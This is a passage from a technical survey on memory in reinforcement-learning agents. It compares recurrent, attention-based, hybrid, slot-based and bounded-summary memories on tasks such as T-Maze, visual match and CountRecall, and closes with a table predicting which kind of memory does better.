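The T-Maze is hard for recurrent models to learn, but some tasks are impossible for any memory of fixed size. In one such task, an agent sees $n$ random bits and must then report the bit at a randomly chosen position. Asking about a position where two strings differ distinguishes them. By the definition of a state, each string therefore needs its own, so the agent must have $2^n$ states, or $n$ bits of memory, and can't safely discard any of the history. An agent that keeps 64 bits out of 1,000 and guesses the others has an expected return of only 0.53.

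Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, measured this trade-off in language models with 340 million parameters. Their hybrid runs attention over a window of recent tokens alongside DeltaNet, the linear recurrent model that can track parity if it allows negative factors. This is the average accuracy on three tasks that require finding facts in a text:

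| Model | Tokens that attention can reach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | none | 17.4% |
| Hybrid | 64 | 19.8% |
| Hybrid | 512 | 25.3% |
| Hybrid | 1,024 | 40.4% |
| Transformer | 2,048 | 44.7% |

On parity, a small version of the hybrid was perfect on strings longer than those in training, but only if DeltaNet received each symbol immediately. When DeltaNet received symbols only after they had left the attention window, the hybrid did little better than guessing. So a model can combine both kinds of memory, but on the retrieval tasks the hybrid came close to the transformer only with a window of 1,024 tokens, half as many as the transformer could attend to.

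The visual-match task gives a less clear result. An agent sees a colour, spends a long time collecting apples in a room, and must then go to the square of that colour. In Irie and colleagues' 780-step version, a transformer with full history outperformed DeltaNet, and a hybrid with a 64-step attention window closed most of the gap. The hybrid had three layers, so its attention could reach back fewer than 200 steps, even by passing information from layer to layer. Its DeltaNet component must therefore have carried the colour across the 750 steps in the room. The attention may have helped with recent events or made training easier.

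These results come from three training runs per model and vary widely. Only one transformer run reached 100% success. Lu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on their version of the task, with the LRU ahead of the GPT. Returns can also be misleading here because apples earn rewards too. At long delays, Ni and colleagues' transformers collected many more apples than their LSTMs but chose the right colour only about a third of the time, about as often as guessing among the three would.

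### Memories of fixed size that last

A fixed-size memory can keep a cue for a very long time if most updates don't change it. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, gave each layer of a transformer a set of memory slots. The model reads 10 steps at a time, then writes to an empty slot or, if there is none, to the slot it updated least recently. After training on sequences of 30 steps, it solved every T-Maze they tested, including those with corridors of a million steps.

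When there are no empty slots, the model blends new content into an old slot. If the new content has weight $\lambda$, the original content has weight $(1-\lambda)^k$ after $k$ such updates. A cue lasts a million steps only if $\lambda = 0$ or the network keeps writing it back.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could learn that behaviour from rewards. The T-Maze also requires remembering only one bit. On a robot task that involves recalling a colour, the model succeeded 89% of the time with three colours but only 19% with five, which is about chance. In separate tests with three colours, success fell sharply when there were fewer slots than segments in the episode.

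Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, used rewards to train a transformer with a bounded summary. It attends to at most 32 recent steps. When that buffer is full, the model writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then clears the buffer. They tested it in a dark room where the agent has to find a key and then a door, over and over, and in a maze with unfamiliar controls. Training lasted 500 steps per task, but the tests continued for 4,000:

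| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors opened in a 500-step task | Doors opened in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals in the last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history transformer | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Bounded summary | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |

At 500 steps, agents with the three types of memory had opened similar numbers of doors. Later scores should be higher because the agent has already found the key and door, but the full-history transformer hardly improved, and in the maze it almost stopped reaching goals. Its contexts were up to eight times longer than in training. Clearing its memory before each attempt at a maze did not prevent the decline, so old information was not the only problem.

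The agents did use the summary. When Wang, Xue and colleagues replaced it with one from another room, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room. One-token and 16-token summaries worked about equally well in the key task, which requires only a few facts. But after the layout changed, the agent recovered in only about a third of rooms.

*Memory Gym* (2023) reports a similar advantage for recurrence in three games with no fixed end. A GRU clearly outperformed Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries stored vectors from one segment to the next.

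### Predicting which memory will earn more

How far back an agent has to remember is a poor guide. By Ni and colleagues' definition, the T-Maze and the PARITY game both have a memory length equal to the whole episode, but the GPT did best on one and badly on the other. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the number of bits involved. It is more useful to ask how many past facts could matter, and whether the agent has to combine them in order:

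| What the agent needs from the past | Example | Memory that tends to earn more |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from long ago | T-Maze | Attention, or a memory that protects stored facts |
| Any one of many facts | Finding facts in a text | Full history |
| A count of many facts | CountRecall | Either, at the lengths used in training |
| Many facts combined in order | SYM(5) | A recurrent state with a suitable update |

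In CountRecall, the agent sees 104 cards and has to say how many of a given category have appeared so far. The full-history transformer of Wang, Xue and colleagues was right 99.8% of the time and their bounded summary 98.9%. The count depends on every card but not on their order, and attention is good at counting. Order doesn't matter in PARITY either, but PARITY belongs with SYM(5) in this table because each additional 1 changes the answer, and a model that keeps a running state doesn't have to decode an ever-larger total.

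The rule predicts how well a memory can perform after enough training, at lengths similar to those in training. Robot control needs only a few recent facts, so by this rule either memory should work. The GPT's low scores there probably reflect slow learning. The key task also needs only a few facts, and full history was good enough for 500 steps, but the bounded summary worked better for an agent that has to keep working for 4,000.
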